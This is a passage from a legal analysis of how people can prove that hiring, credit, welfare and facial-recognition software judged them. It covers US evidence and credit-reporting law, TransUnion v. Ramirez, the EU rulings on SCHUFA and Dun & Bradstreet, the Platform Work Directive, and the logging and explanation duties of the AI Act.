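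The rule could give limited help to people whom software has judged. Once workers prove that they did some unpaid work, it lets them estimate how much. An applicant who could prove that a company's software had scored her might similarly estimate how often, but she could not use an estimate to prove that it had scored her at all. The Court also relied on the employer's legal duty to keep time records, and that reasoning would not apply to a company legally required to delete its data.

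A separate rule, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, applies when a party loses electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to draw an adverse inference only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of the information, and even gross carelessness does not meet that standard.

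The consequences for a hiring software vendor would depend on how the scores disappeared:

- **Destruction.** A rejected applicant threatens to sue, and the vendor wipes her scores so that she cannot use them. The judge can tell the jury to presume that they would have helped her, or even decide the case in her favour.
- **Routine deletion.** The system erases all scores after six months. If it did so before the vendor had reason to expect a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) does not apply. If the vendor lets the routine continue after receiving her complaint, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, but an adverse inference still requires intent.
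- **No record.** The software ranks applicants on a recruiter's screen and never saves the result. The vendor has not lost any stored information, so the rule gives the applicant very little.

The boundary between deleting a record and never creating one can be unclear. In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in California held that visitor data in the temporary memory of TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, counted as electronic evidence. The judge ordered the site to start preserving the data but did not punish it for data already lost, because the site had believed in good faith that it had no duty to keep that data. It can be similarly unclear whether discarding a biometric template that exists for a fraction of a second counts as deleting a record or never creating one.

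The duty to preserve evidence begins when a company should expect a lawsuit, so people who do not know that software has judged them cannot trigger it. A company may also break a general retention rule, such as the one-year rule for hiring records, without breaching its duty to preserve evidence for a particular case.

### Who can sue on other people's behalf?

An organisation could collect evidence from many people and complain about a system without waiting for one of them to discover what the system did, but legal systems differ greatly in whether they allow this. Zußner (2026) considered the question for Austria in *A Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm*, part of a comparative casebook in which contributors from ten other legal systems did the same for theirs.

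They all discussed the same invented case. A government's software flags Mr Capone for possible benefit fraud, and he cannot prove that he was unemployed. An association for unemployed people, of which he is a member, wants to join his case and argue that the software discriminates against foreigners. The contributors' answers included these:

| Legal system | Could the association take part? |
|---|---|
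| United States | Probably, if a member could sue and the claim does not require members to participate individually |
| Netherlands | Probably, and it could also challenge the software itself in the civil courts |
| Italy | Yes, if its statute shows that it works for unemployed people; it could sue separately if the measure harms its own purpose |
| Spain | Yes, but it would have little chance of obtaining the algorithm |
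| EU courts | Arguably, but only to support arguments Mr Capone had already made |
| Germany | No, with exceptions in areas such as environmental law |
| United Kingdom | Probably not in a human rights claim, which only a victim can bring |
| China | No, although Mr Capone could sue and the government would bear the burden of proof |

The American approach requires an association to have a member who could sue alone. It suits Mr Capone, who has received a demand for money. An association of people who may have missed an advertisement would have as much difficulty as its members in showing that they were affected. The Italian employment rule in the Deliveroo case, by contrast, applies when nobody can identify the individual victims.

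Even if the association proves discrimination, Mr Capone may still have to repay the benefit. The German contributors, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, explain that he would owe the money because he could not prove he was entitled to it. Bias in how people were selected for investigation would not change that.

The Dutch contributors, Verboeket and van den Brink, describe how secrecy hurt the state's case in the lawsuit over SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. The government refused to disclose its risk models because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court did not order disclosure, but said that without the models it could not check the government's account of how SyRI worked. This counted against the government when it had to justify the interference with private life, and the court held that the SyRI legislation violated the European Convention on Human Rights.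 Staying silent is riskier for a defendant that already has to justify its conduct than it was for Royal Mail.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive should soon reduce riders' need to sue just to find out how a ranking works. Adopted in 2024, it sets rules for companies that organise work through apps, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

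For riders, the main changes concerning information are:

- The platform must tell them in writing which automated systems it uses, the main factors these consider and how much each one counts. It must also inform their representatives.
- They can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system made or supported. They must receive written reasons if the platform suspends their account or refuses to pay them.
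- They can ask the platform to review such a decision, and it must reply within two weeks.
- In a lawsuit, the court can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information.

Deliveroo mentioned reliability and participation on its website but did not explain how it calculated them. Under the directive, riders should be able to learn how a late cancellation affects their score before they lose a shift. A union could use the same information to challenge the ranking without reconstructing it from riders' experience.

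The directive also shifts the burden of proof on employment status. If the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship and the platform must prove otherwise (Digital Policy Alert, *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*, 2026). The directive does not create a general presumption that an unexplained ranking is discriminatory, so riders would still rely on equality law for such a presumption.

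The right to an explanation helps a rider whose account stops working, because she will ask why. If the software offers a well-paid delivery to somebody else, she may never know she was considered for it. Her representatives can examine the general rules, but these will not show which deliveries she missed.

For now, most riders cannot rely on the new rules. Only four member states met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). Simet and Bacciarelli list Germany and Denmark among eight countries that had not published a draft. A directive does not impose duties on private companies until a state makes it national law, so a rider in Berlin still depends on the GDPR and existing German law.

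### Does this punish companies for deleting data?

A company might object that under these rules a court may demand proof that the company cannot give because it lawfully deleted the data.

Even a company that has done nothing wrong faces this risk. Suppose 1,000 employers treat older applicants fairly, and an investigator tests each one for an age gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. About 50 will show a gap by chance, and in about half of those, older applicants will have done worse. Some of these employers could face a claim that gets past the first step, and any that have deleted their records will find it harder to defend themselves.

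Even when a company has deleted its records, the claimant has to produce other evidence before the burden shifts, and *Efobi* shows that this can be difficult. The company can also often answer the claim without a file on each person. Deliveroo could have explained its formula without revealing anything about a rider. Marta's employer could delete the applications but keep the software's settings and version and the pass rate for each age group.

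Some claims require individual records, and the GDPR makes an exception to the right to erasure for data that an organisation needs to establish or defend legal claims. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to raise a discrimination claim with the employer, so an employer can justify keeping applications for a few months without keeping them for years.

The objection is strongest where the law requires immediate deletion, as with police scans that match nobody. In those cases, a court could fairly expect only records of the deployment, such as the camera's settings.

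The Deliveroo case raises a harder form of the objection, because the company argued that it did not collect the reasons for riders' absences. To excuse riders who were striking or ill, it might have had to ask about union activity and health, which are types of information the GDPR protects especially strictly. The judge said riders should be able to give a legally protected reason and support it with evidence. The company would then collect this data only from riders who chose to provide it, but some strikers might prefer a lower score to telling the company they had been on strike. Deliveroo avoided the problem by giving all riders access to the booking calendar at the same time.

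## Credit: notices, inquiry records and people who were never told

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing a loan. A rejected borrower should therefore have something Derek Mobley lacked, a document that names who made the decision and on what grounds. Two federal statutes create most of the paper trail. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs credit bureaus, which compile files on people's borrowing and sell reports from them. (The plaintiffs suing Eightfold want courts to apply the Fair Credit Reporting Act to hiring scores.)

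### Four records of one refusal

Suppose Nadia applies for a $12,000 car loan on 2 March 2026. The lender buys her credit report, its scoring software rejects her, and it writes to her on 20 March. There should then be four records:

1. The refusal notice. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell her its decision. The notice must be in writing and name the lender and its federal regulator, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. It must also give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days.
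2. The credit report notice. If the lender relied even partly on a bureau's report, it must tell her so, name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used. It must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit checks.
3. The lender's file. The lender must keep her application and the notices for 25 months, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication.
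4. The inquiry record. If Nadia asks the bureau for her file, it must list everyone who obtained her report in the past year, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment.

| Record | What Nadia can prove with it | What she still cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal notice | This lender refused her, on these main grounds | Whether it treated similar people differently |
| Credit report notice | The lender used a bureau's data and a particular score | How much weight the lender gave the score |
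| Lender's file | What the lender knew about her | How the scoring model worked, if the lender has since replaced it |
| Inquiry record | A named company obtained her report on a certain date | What the company decided |

The inquiry record is the most useful of these to someone who does not know a decision was made about them. If a landlord checked Nadia's credit and never replied, she could find the landlord's name in the record. But a company that scores her using only its own data does not appear there.

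The refusal notice can also help her work out whether software or a person turned her down. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to come from the stage she failed. If she passed the scoring software and a loan officer then refused her, the lender must give the officer's reasons. This is only a clue, because the same factor can matter at both stages, but Workday's applicants do not get it.

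The reasons must be the real ones, even if an applicant would find them odd. The commentary's example is the age of her car. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It also has some choice about which reasons to list. The commentary approves two ways of choosing them, both of which look for the factors on which she fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other the average for all applicants. With invented scores, they could produce this:

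| Factor | Nadia's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Card balances | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 22 |

Card balances are the first reason under both methods, because she scores 25 points below one average and 30 below the other. The second reason is length of residence under the first method (10 points below, compared with 5 for payment history) and payment history under the second (20 points below, compared with 12 for length of residence). If a lender uses the first method and lists only two reasons, an error in her payment history could go unmentioned.

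The records also expire at different times. Nadia has until March 2031, five years, to sue under ECOA, but the lender can discard her file in April 2028 unless it has learned of an investigation or lawsuit. The bureau does not have to list the inquiry after March 2027. The notices are the only records she can keep herself for as long as she needs them.

If a lender never sends the credit report notice, most federal courts will not let the applicant sue over it, because they read the Fair Credit Reporting Act as leaving enforcement to regulators. She can, however, sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if the lender fails to send a refusal notice.

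Proving discrimination is harder. Mortgage lenders must collect data on applicants' race and sex, but other consumer lenders generally may not ask about race, so a car loan file is unlikely to contain the data needed to reveal a disparity. Lenders may test themselves for discrimination, and the CFPB requires them to keep the methods and results for 25 months. But ECOA lets a lender withhold the results of some self-tests if it corrects any problems it finds, so an applicant may not be able to use them.

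### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*: 8,185 false alerts

A person whose credit file contains a serious error may still lack standing to claim damages. On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told him that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name.

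The alert came from TransUnion. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) describes how, for businesses that had opted into the service, the company checked their customers' names against this Treasury Department list. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of people who merely shared a name with someone on the list.

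Ramirez asked for his file the next day. TransUnion sent a copy that left out the alert. It then sent a separate letter about the alert, but without the required summary of his rights. He sued on behalf of everyone to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter between 1 January and 26 July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. A jury awarded each of them $7,337.30, or more than $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced this to about $40 million.

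Before the trial, both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to potential creditors during those seven months, and had not sent those of the other 6,332. The justices held that only the 1,853 had standing to claim damages over the false alerts. Kavanaugh compared the harm to defamation, which traditionally requires a statement to reach a third party. In his view, an alert that stayed in TransUnion's database harmed nobody, like an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might send the alert later could not justify damages, but it could justify an order against sending it if the risk was imminent and substantial.

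The agreed figures presumably came from TransUnion's own records, since it is hard to see who else could have known what it had sold about 8,185 people. Without those records, most of the 1,853 would have struggled to show that they belonged to the group with standing. Their inquiry records would have shown which companies had obtained a report, but not whether the report carried the alert, which only some companies had ordered.

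The plaintiffs argued that many of the 6,332 had probably been harmed too. They sought damages for 46 months, but the agreement covered only seven. Everyone in the class had asked for their file, which people often do when they are about to borrow, so TransUnion had probably sent many more alerts in the other 39 months. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but found the inferences too weak to show that TransUnion had sent alerts about any particular number of them.

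A rough calculation gives the plaintiffs' argument some support. TransUnion sent out reports on about 22.6 per cent of the class in seven months. At that rate, the chance that it sent a given person's report at least once in the other 39 months would be 1 − 0.774^(39/7), or about 76 per cent. This is probably too high, because people were more likely than usual to be seeking credit around the time they asked for their files. At half the rate, the chance would still be about 51 per cent.

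The majority wanted evidence about the individuals themselves, and suggested that the plaintiffs' lawyers could have contacted them. It cited an old case in which a party had used weak evidence when strong evidence was available, and the Court had inferred that the strong evidence would have hurt that party. In effect, the majority drew an adverse inference against people who did not hold the sales records. The plaintiffs had accepted the seven-month agreement and could have sought records for the other months, so the inference is less unfair than it sounds.

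Kavanaugh also noted that there was no evidence the 6,332 knew about the alerts. If they won, he wrote, many would first learn that they were "injured" when they received a cheque. TransUnion had sent all of them a letter about the alert, but the plaintiffs had not proved that anyone except Ramirez opened it. Not knowing about the alert weakened a person's claim here, which was the opposite of the Strasbourg court's approach in *Klass*.

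### The dissents

Justice Thomas, joined by three other justices, thought Congress had given each consumer a personal right to have their file handled accurately, and that a violation of that right was enough for standing. He also thought the plaintiffs met the majority's own standard. TransUnion had sent false alerts about nearly a quarter of the class in seven months, and he asked what percentage would be enough if a quarter was not. He also considered it plainly harmful to receive a letter that identifies you as a possible terrorist.

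Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Unlike Justice Thomas, she would still require a real harm or a risk of one, but would usually defer to Congress on what counts as either.

The dissenters are more convincing on the risk, because TransUnion had compiled the reports for sale, which makes them less like the private letter in a drawer to which the majority compared them. The majority is more convincing on damages, because paying all 8,185 people the same amount gave someone whose report never left the database as much as Ramirez, who was refused a car.

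Thomas pointed out that state courts could still hear such claims, a route that plaintiffs who missed advertisements have also used.

A footnote in the majority opinion could matter for automated lending. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had already passed the alerts to its own staff and to the firms that printed its letters. Kavanaugh replied that defamation generally requires evidence that somebody read a document rather than merely processed it. He did not demand such evidence for the 1,853 people whose reports went to outside businesses. But a lender might argue that if only its software processed an applicant's report, nobody received the false statement. That argument should fail if the software refused her a loan, because the refusal is itself a harm. It would be harder to overcome if she got the loan anyway.

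### Borrowers who were never refused

The American notices are designed for people who apply and are turned down. Other people can lose out without receiving one.

In prescreening, a lender gives a credit bureau its criteria, receives a list of people who meet them, and sends those people offers. Nobody tells the people left off the list. The lender must keep the text of the offer, its selection criteria and any related complaints for 25 months, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Record Retention for Prescreened Credit Solicitations*. If the criteria excluded certain postcodes, a woman living in one of them could use the criteria and her address to show that she had no chance of being chosen. But she would first have to suspect the exclusion and persuade a court to order disclosure, whereas a regulator can ask for the criteria directly.

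Others give up before applying. Under the CFPB's commentary, if a woman asks a mortgage lender what she might qualify for and the lender tells her the likely amount and rate, she may have made only an inquiry. If the lender evaluates her details and tells her it would not approve her, it has refused an application and must send a notice. A lender that gives her a vague answer, or never advertises where she lives, does not have to send her anything.

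A third group gets the loan but pays more. A lender can satisfy its duty to notify a successful applicant just by handing over the money. If Nadia asks for a loan at 7 per cent and the lender offers 10, she is entitled to reasons only if she turns the offer down. If she accepts, she pays about $1,040 more over five years. A separate federal rule requires a notice when a credit report leads to materially worse terms than many other customers get, but lenders can generally avoid that notice by giving all applicants their credit scores. Nadia cannot tell from her score whether other people with the same score paid less.

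Regulators have sometimes found such differences without a complaint from borrowers. In 2013, the car finance company Ally agreed to pay $98 million to settle federal allegations that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid more because of dealers' mark-ups. Ally had no record of borrowers' race, so the regulators estimated it from names and addresses, a method open to challenge. The borrowers could hardly have discovered the pattern, since each saw only their own interest rate.

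### The federal lending rule of 2026

The allegations against Ally relied on disparate impact. The CFPB has now abandoned that theory under ECOA, taking the position in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July that the statute does not authorise such claims. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026)).

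The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate rather than on bad impressions among consumers or marketing aimed at particular groups. Rouzer, writing for a consumer law group whose lawyers are challenging the change, says in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) that the old version stopped lenders from choosing not to open branches in Black communities or market to them.

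Someone who hears a lender say it does not want customers like her therefore still has a claim, but she will find it much harder to bring one if the lender quietly avoids her neighbourhood. The housing advertisement cases had a similar result.

The rule may not decide private lawsuits. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the CFPB's interpretation. Congress has not changed the statute, and since 2024 federal judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading. For home loans, borrowers can also use the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact. But an individual who sues will have to gather the statistics that a regulator could have demanded from the lender.

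On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued to overturn the changes. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. States can also make their own rules. New Jersey adopted one on disparate impact, and mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

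### *SCHUFA*: when the score is the decision

In Europe, the main question has been whether a credit bureau that only supplies a score is responsible for the decision. OQ, a German consumer, was refused credit because of a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase some data. SCHUFA gave the score and a general description of its method, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

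Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a consumer could face a lender that does not know how the score works and a bureau that knows but says it made no decision. People who apply for jobs through Workday face much the same problem when Workday says that employers make the decisions.

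The restriction is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out. There are exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case and whether an exception applied (MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*).

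A consumer would find it hard to prove that a lender draws strongly on a score, because only the lender knows what share of low-scoring applicants it approves, and a single refusal letter does not reveal this. If a bank approves 2 out of every 1,000 applicants who score below a certain level, the score effectively determines the outcome, but it probably does not if the bank approves 300.

The main benefit for someone who has never heard of the score is that the prohibition still protects her and a regulator can enforce it without a complaint from her. If the score counts as a decision, the bureau must also tell people that it makes automated decisions about them, though in practice this may be a paragraph in a privacy notice that she never reads.

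*SCHUFA* and *TransUnion* both depend on what someone else does with the bureau's data. A score that no lender uses is unlikely to be a decision under Article 22, and an alert that TransUnion never sent was not an injury. But a European can still ask the bureau for her data and have errors corrected before anyone relies on them. An American can also ask for her file and dispute errors, although *TransUnion* makes it harder for her to get damages from a bureau that handled the file carelessly but never sent it out.

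### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: what the bureau must explain

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She complained to the data protection authority, and the dispute over what the bureau had to tell her reached the EU's Court of Justice.

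On 27 February 2025, the judges held that the bureau must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. They made three further points:

- A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and nor is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either.
- It may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.
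- If the bureau claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. National law cannot exclude her right as a general rule whenever trade secrets are involved.

The second point describes a counterfactual explanation, the kind that Huang and Grote found poor at exposing errors. If Dun & Bradstreet had confused CK with somebody else, learning that a higher income would have changed the result would not help her. The duty to explain what the bureau did with her data is more useful, because she could compare that data with the facts. A judge who can see the trade secrets could also check whether the explanation is true, which CK could not do.

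The right to an explanation depends on a request, so it does little for someone who suspects nothing. She doesn't have to give a reason for an access request, so she could realistically write to a few large credit bureaus just in case, but not to every shop and phone company that might run its own score. CK knew what to ask about because the operator had told her that she failed a credit check.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, should make such information more common. Lenders must tell consumers when they reject an application and whether they assessed it using automated processing, and consumers can ask for an explanation and a human review. Lenders must also disclose when they have used automated processing to personalise an offer, which helps people who might otherwise not realise that others got a different price. Someone whom no lender makes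 an offer to would still receive no notice.

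## What European law on AI requires to be recorded and presumed

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mainly a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, and most of its other duties concern "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes facial recognition, software that filters job applications, credit scoring, and software that helps public authorities decide who gets benefits. The duties fall on providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them. Some duties produce records or notices that an affected person could use as proof.

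### What the logs must contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists three purposes for these logs: identifying when the system becomes risky or changes substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Helping people prove that the system judged them is not one of the purposes. A hiring tool's log might therefore record errors and software versions without an entry for each applicant.

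The minimum is more specific for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. The log must contain:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the results.

Article 12's list of what must be logged does not include scans that match nobody, so deleting them is compatible with the article. The list is only a minimum, so the article does not forbid logging these scans, but an operator would find that hard to justify under data protection law. "Match" appears to mean any match the software reports, even a wrong one. The log would therefore include a man whom the software confused with his brother, as happened to Shaun Thompson in London.

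The list also leaves out the camera's location, the similarity threshold and the number of faces scanned, and it does not define "each use". If a use is a day's deployment, the log records only that the system ran from, say, 10 am to 4 pm. If every search of the database is a use, the log has a timed entry for each face, even after the system has deleted the face. A woman who photographed herself in front of the camera at 2.03 pm could then show that the system was searching at that moment. Treating a day's deployment as one use seems the more natural reading, because a start and end time mean little for a search that takes a fraction of a second.

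Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* has the same rule for deployers. Both must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, but other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Six months is much longer than the 31 days South Wales Police kept its match reports, but half the one-year federal minimum for American hiring records.

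### A passer-by

The Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they need a national law that allows it and, except in emergencies, advance permission from a court or independent authority. They must notify regulators of each use.

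A woman who walks past a lawful police camera will have difficulty showing that it affected her. If she matched nobody, the log need not contain anything about her. Article 26(11) generally requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when a system is making, or helping to make, decisions about them. For law enforcement, however, it refers to the EU's data protection directive for the police, which mainly requires them to make general information available, for example on a website. She also has no right to an explanation, because that right depends on a decision about her, and the police just let her walk on.

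If a supermarket could lawfully check customers against a list of suspected shoplifters, it would have to tell her about the system, because the police exception would not apply. That notice and a card payment would be good evidence that the system had scanned her.

The police can also run facial recognition on recorded footage. If they use it to search for a particular suspect, they need permission within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification from facts directly linked to the offence. They must document each use in the police file, where regulators can inspect it. Nikolay Glukhin had no such document when he tried to prove how the Moscow police had found him.

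If the authority refuses permission, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. Deleting the data protects the person they were looking for, but it removes evidence of a search that may have been unlawful. The police file should still record the use, though perhaps without enough detail to show whom it concerned.

### A job applicant

Marta, the rejected 57-year-old, would be in a better position if the Act applied to the software that screened her, because the employer would have to tell her that the software was being used on her. According to the Act's preamble, the notice should also mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and her right to an explanation.

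But Article 26(11) does not specify when or how the employer must tell her, and it does not require the employer to reveal her score. A company might put the same sentence about AI in all its job advertisements. She could not learn from that sentence whether the company had switched the software off for her vacancy, or whether a recruiter had filled the job without opening her score.

She could then ask for an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, she has to meet four conditions:

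1. The deployer made a decision about her.
2. It did so on the basis of output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure.
3. The decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree.
4. She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The employer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The fourth condition is easy to meet because it depends on her own view. She is most likely to have trouble meeting the second, because the employer can reply that a recruiter rejected her without relying on the score. Article 86 does not specify who must prove whether the recruiter relied on it.

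The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines to deal with such replies. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes that a deployer which thinks it owes no explanation should have to give its reasons within a short deadline. If the employer wrote to Marta that no software had played a part, she would have a specific statement to test in court. If it did not reply, she could try to use its silence as Galina Meister used her prospective employer's refusal.

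BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which would help people who don't know they can ask. It argues that an explanation should contain enough for someone to recognise a breach of the Act and complain about it. It relies partly on *Ligue des droits humains* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that people need enough information to decide whether it is worth going to court. That case concerned the police, but its reasoning would apply equally to a rejected applicant.

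The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation, but mainly for decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions people make with the software's help, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That is probably true of automatic refusals, but less so of hiring, where a recruiter is usually involved.

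The explanation itself might not help Marta much. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several standard explanations of an automated credit decision, some giving the weight of each factor and others describing similar applicants who had got a different result. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study was small, with nine usable questionnaires and six interviews, but ordinary applicants are unlikely to find such explanations easier to understand than the lawyers did.

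Annex III also covers software that targets job advertisements. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a mechanic's job may be "subject to" that software, but to tell her so, the deployer would have to contact everyone the software had passed over. Housing advertisements are not on the list, so these articles would not help someone in Neuhtah Opiotennione's position.

### A welfare claimant

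Suppose a benefits agency's software gives Irena a high fraud score, and the agency suspends her payments while it investigates. Public authorities must register their use of an Annex III system in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Irena could therefore find out that the agency has such a system even if nobody told her. The passer-by could not find out this way, because the police register their systems in a closed part of the database.

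The suspension has legal effects, so Irena should be able to get an explanation under Article 86. She would have more difficulty if the score had led only to a home visit and officials had then cut her benefits because of what they found. The agency could say it based the decision on the visit. She would get an explanation of the findings but might never learn why the investigators chose her.

National law can also restrict the right to an explanation, and a government might do so to keep its fraud checks secret, as the Dutch state did with SyRI. But Irena's biggest problem is that the agency may not have to comply for several years.

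### Which duties apply now

The EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, a few days before those for Annex III systems were due to take effect. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and that keeping the original date could have raised companies' costs significantly. The timetable is now:

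| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on most live facial recognition by police in public places (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to complain to a regulator (Article 85) | 2 August 2026 |
| Logs, retention and notice for Annex III systems (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Logs and retention for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
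| Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Duties for other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the bans began only in August 2026, although police have had to obey the ban on live facial recognition since 2025.

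The exemption for older systems depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, not on when a particular customer started using it. If a hiring tool went on sale in 2026 and another employer installs it in 2029, neither the provider nor that employer has to log anything under the Act, as long as the design has not changed significantly. Providers update such software often, so they will probably argue with regulators about which changes are significant.

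Irena's agency and the police have until August 2030 if their systems are older ones. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, gives a later date of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's large databases, including those for visas and asylum.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. The Commission made this point in answer to a question about Article 86, in slides published by the Council of the EU. The right therefore probably has no practical effect for now, and people like Marta still have to rely on the GDPR.

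### Complaints without an affected person

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who has grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the Act's national regulator. They do not have to show that the system affected them. This threshold is much lower than the one for standing in court, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account, not decide whether the system wronged the person complaining.

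Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can see the documents that companies keep under the Act. Since the July amendment, they have to request them from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies keep any powers they already had to ask companies directly. If the documents don't show whether a system discriminates, they can ask the authority to arrange a test of it. An investigation like those into Facebook's job advertisements could therefore begin without identifying anyone who had missed a job.

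The amendment also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias in their systems. They may do so only if no other data would work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. An employer might find that its software marks down Black applicants, correct the fault and then delete the data that revealed it. It would still have to record why it had needed the data, so a rejected applicant might learn that the employer had looked for bias, but not necessarily what it had found.

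### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and gives some injured people a way to obtain evidence from a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software.

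A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Suppose a diabetic man follows an app's advice on insulin and collapses from low blood sugar:

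1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting its trade secrets.
2. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. It does the same if he shows that the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused his collapse.
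3. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the collapse if that kind of injury is typical of the defect.
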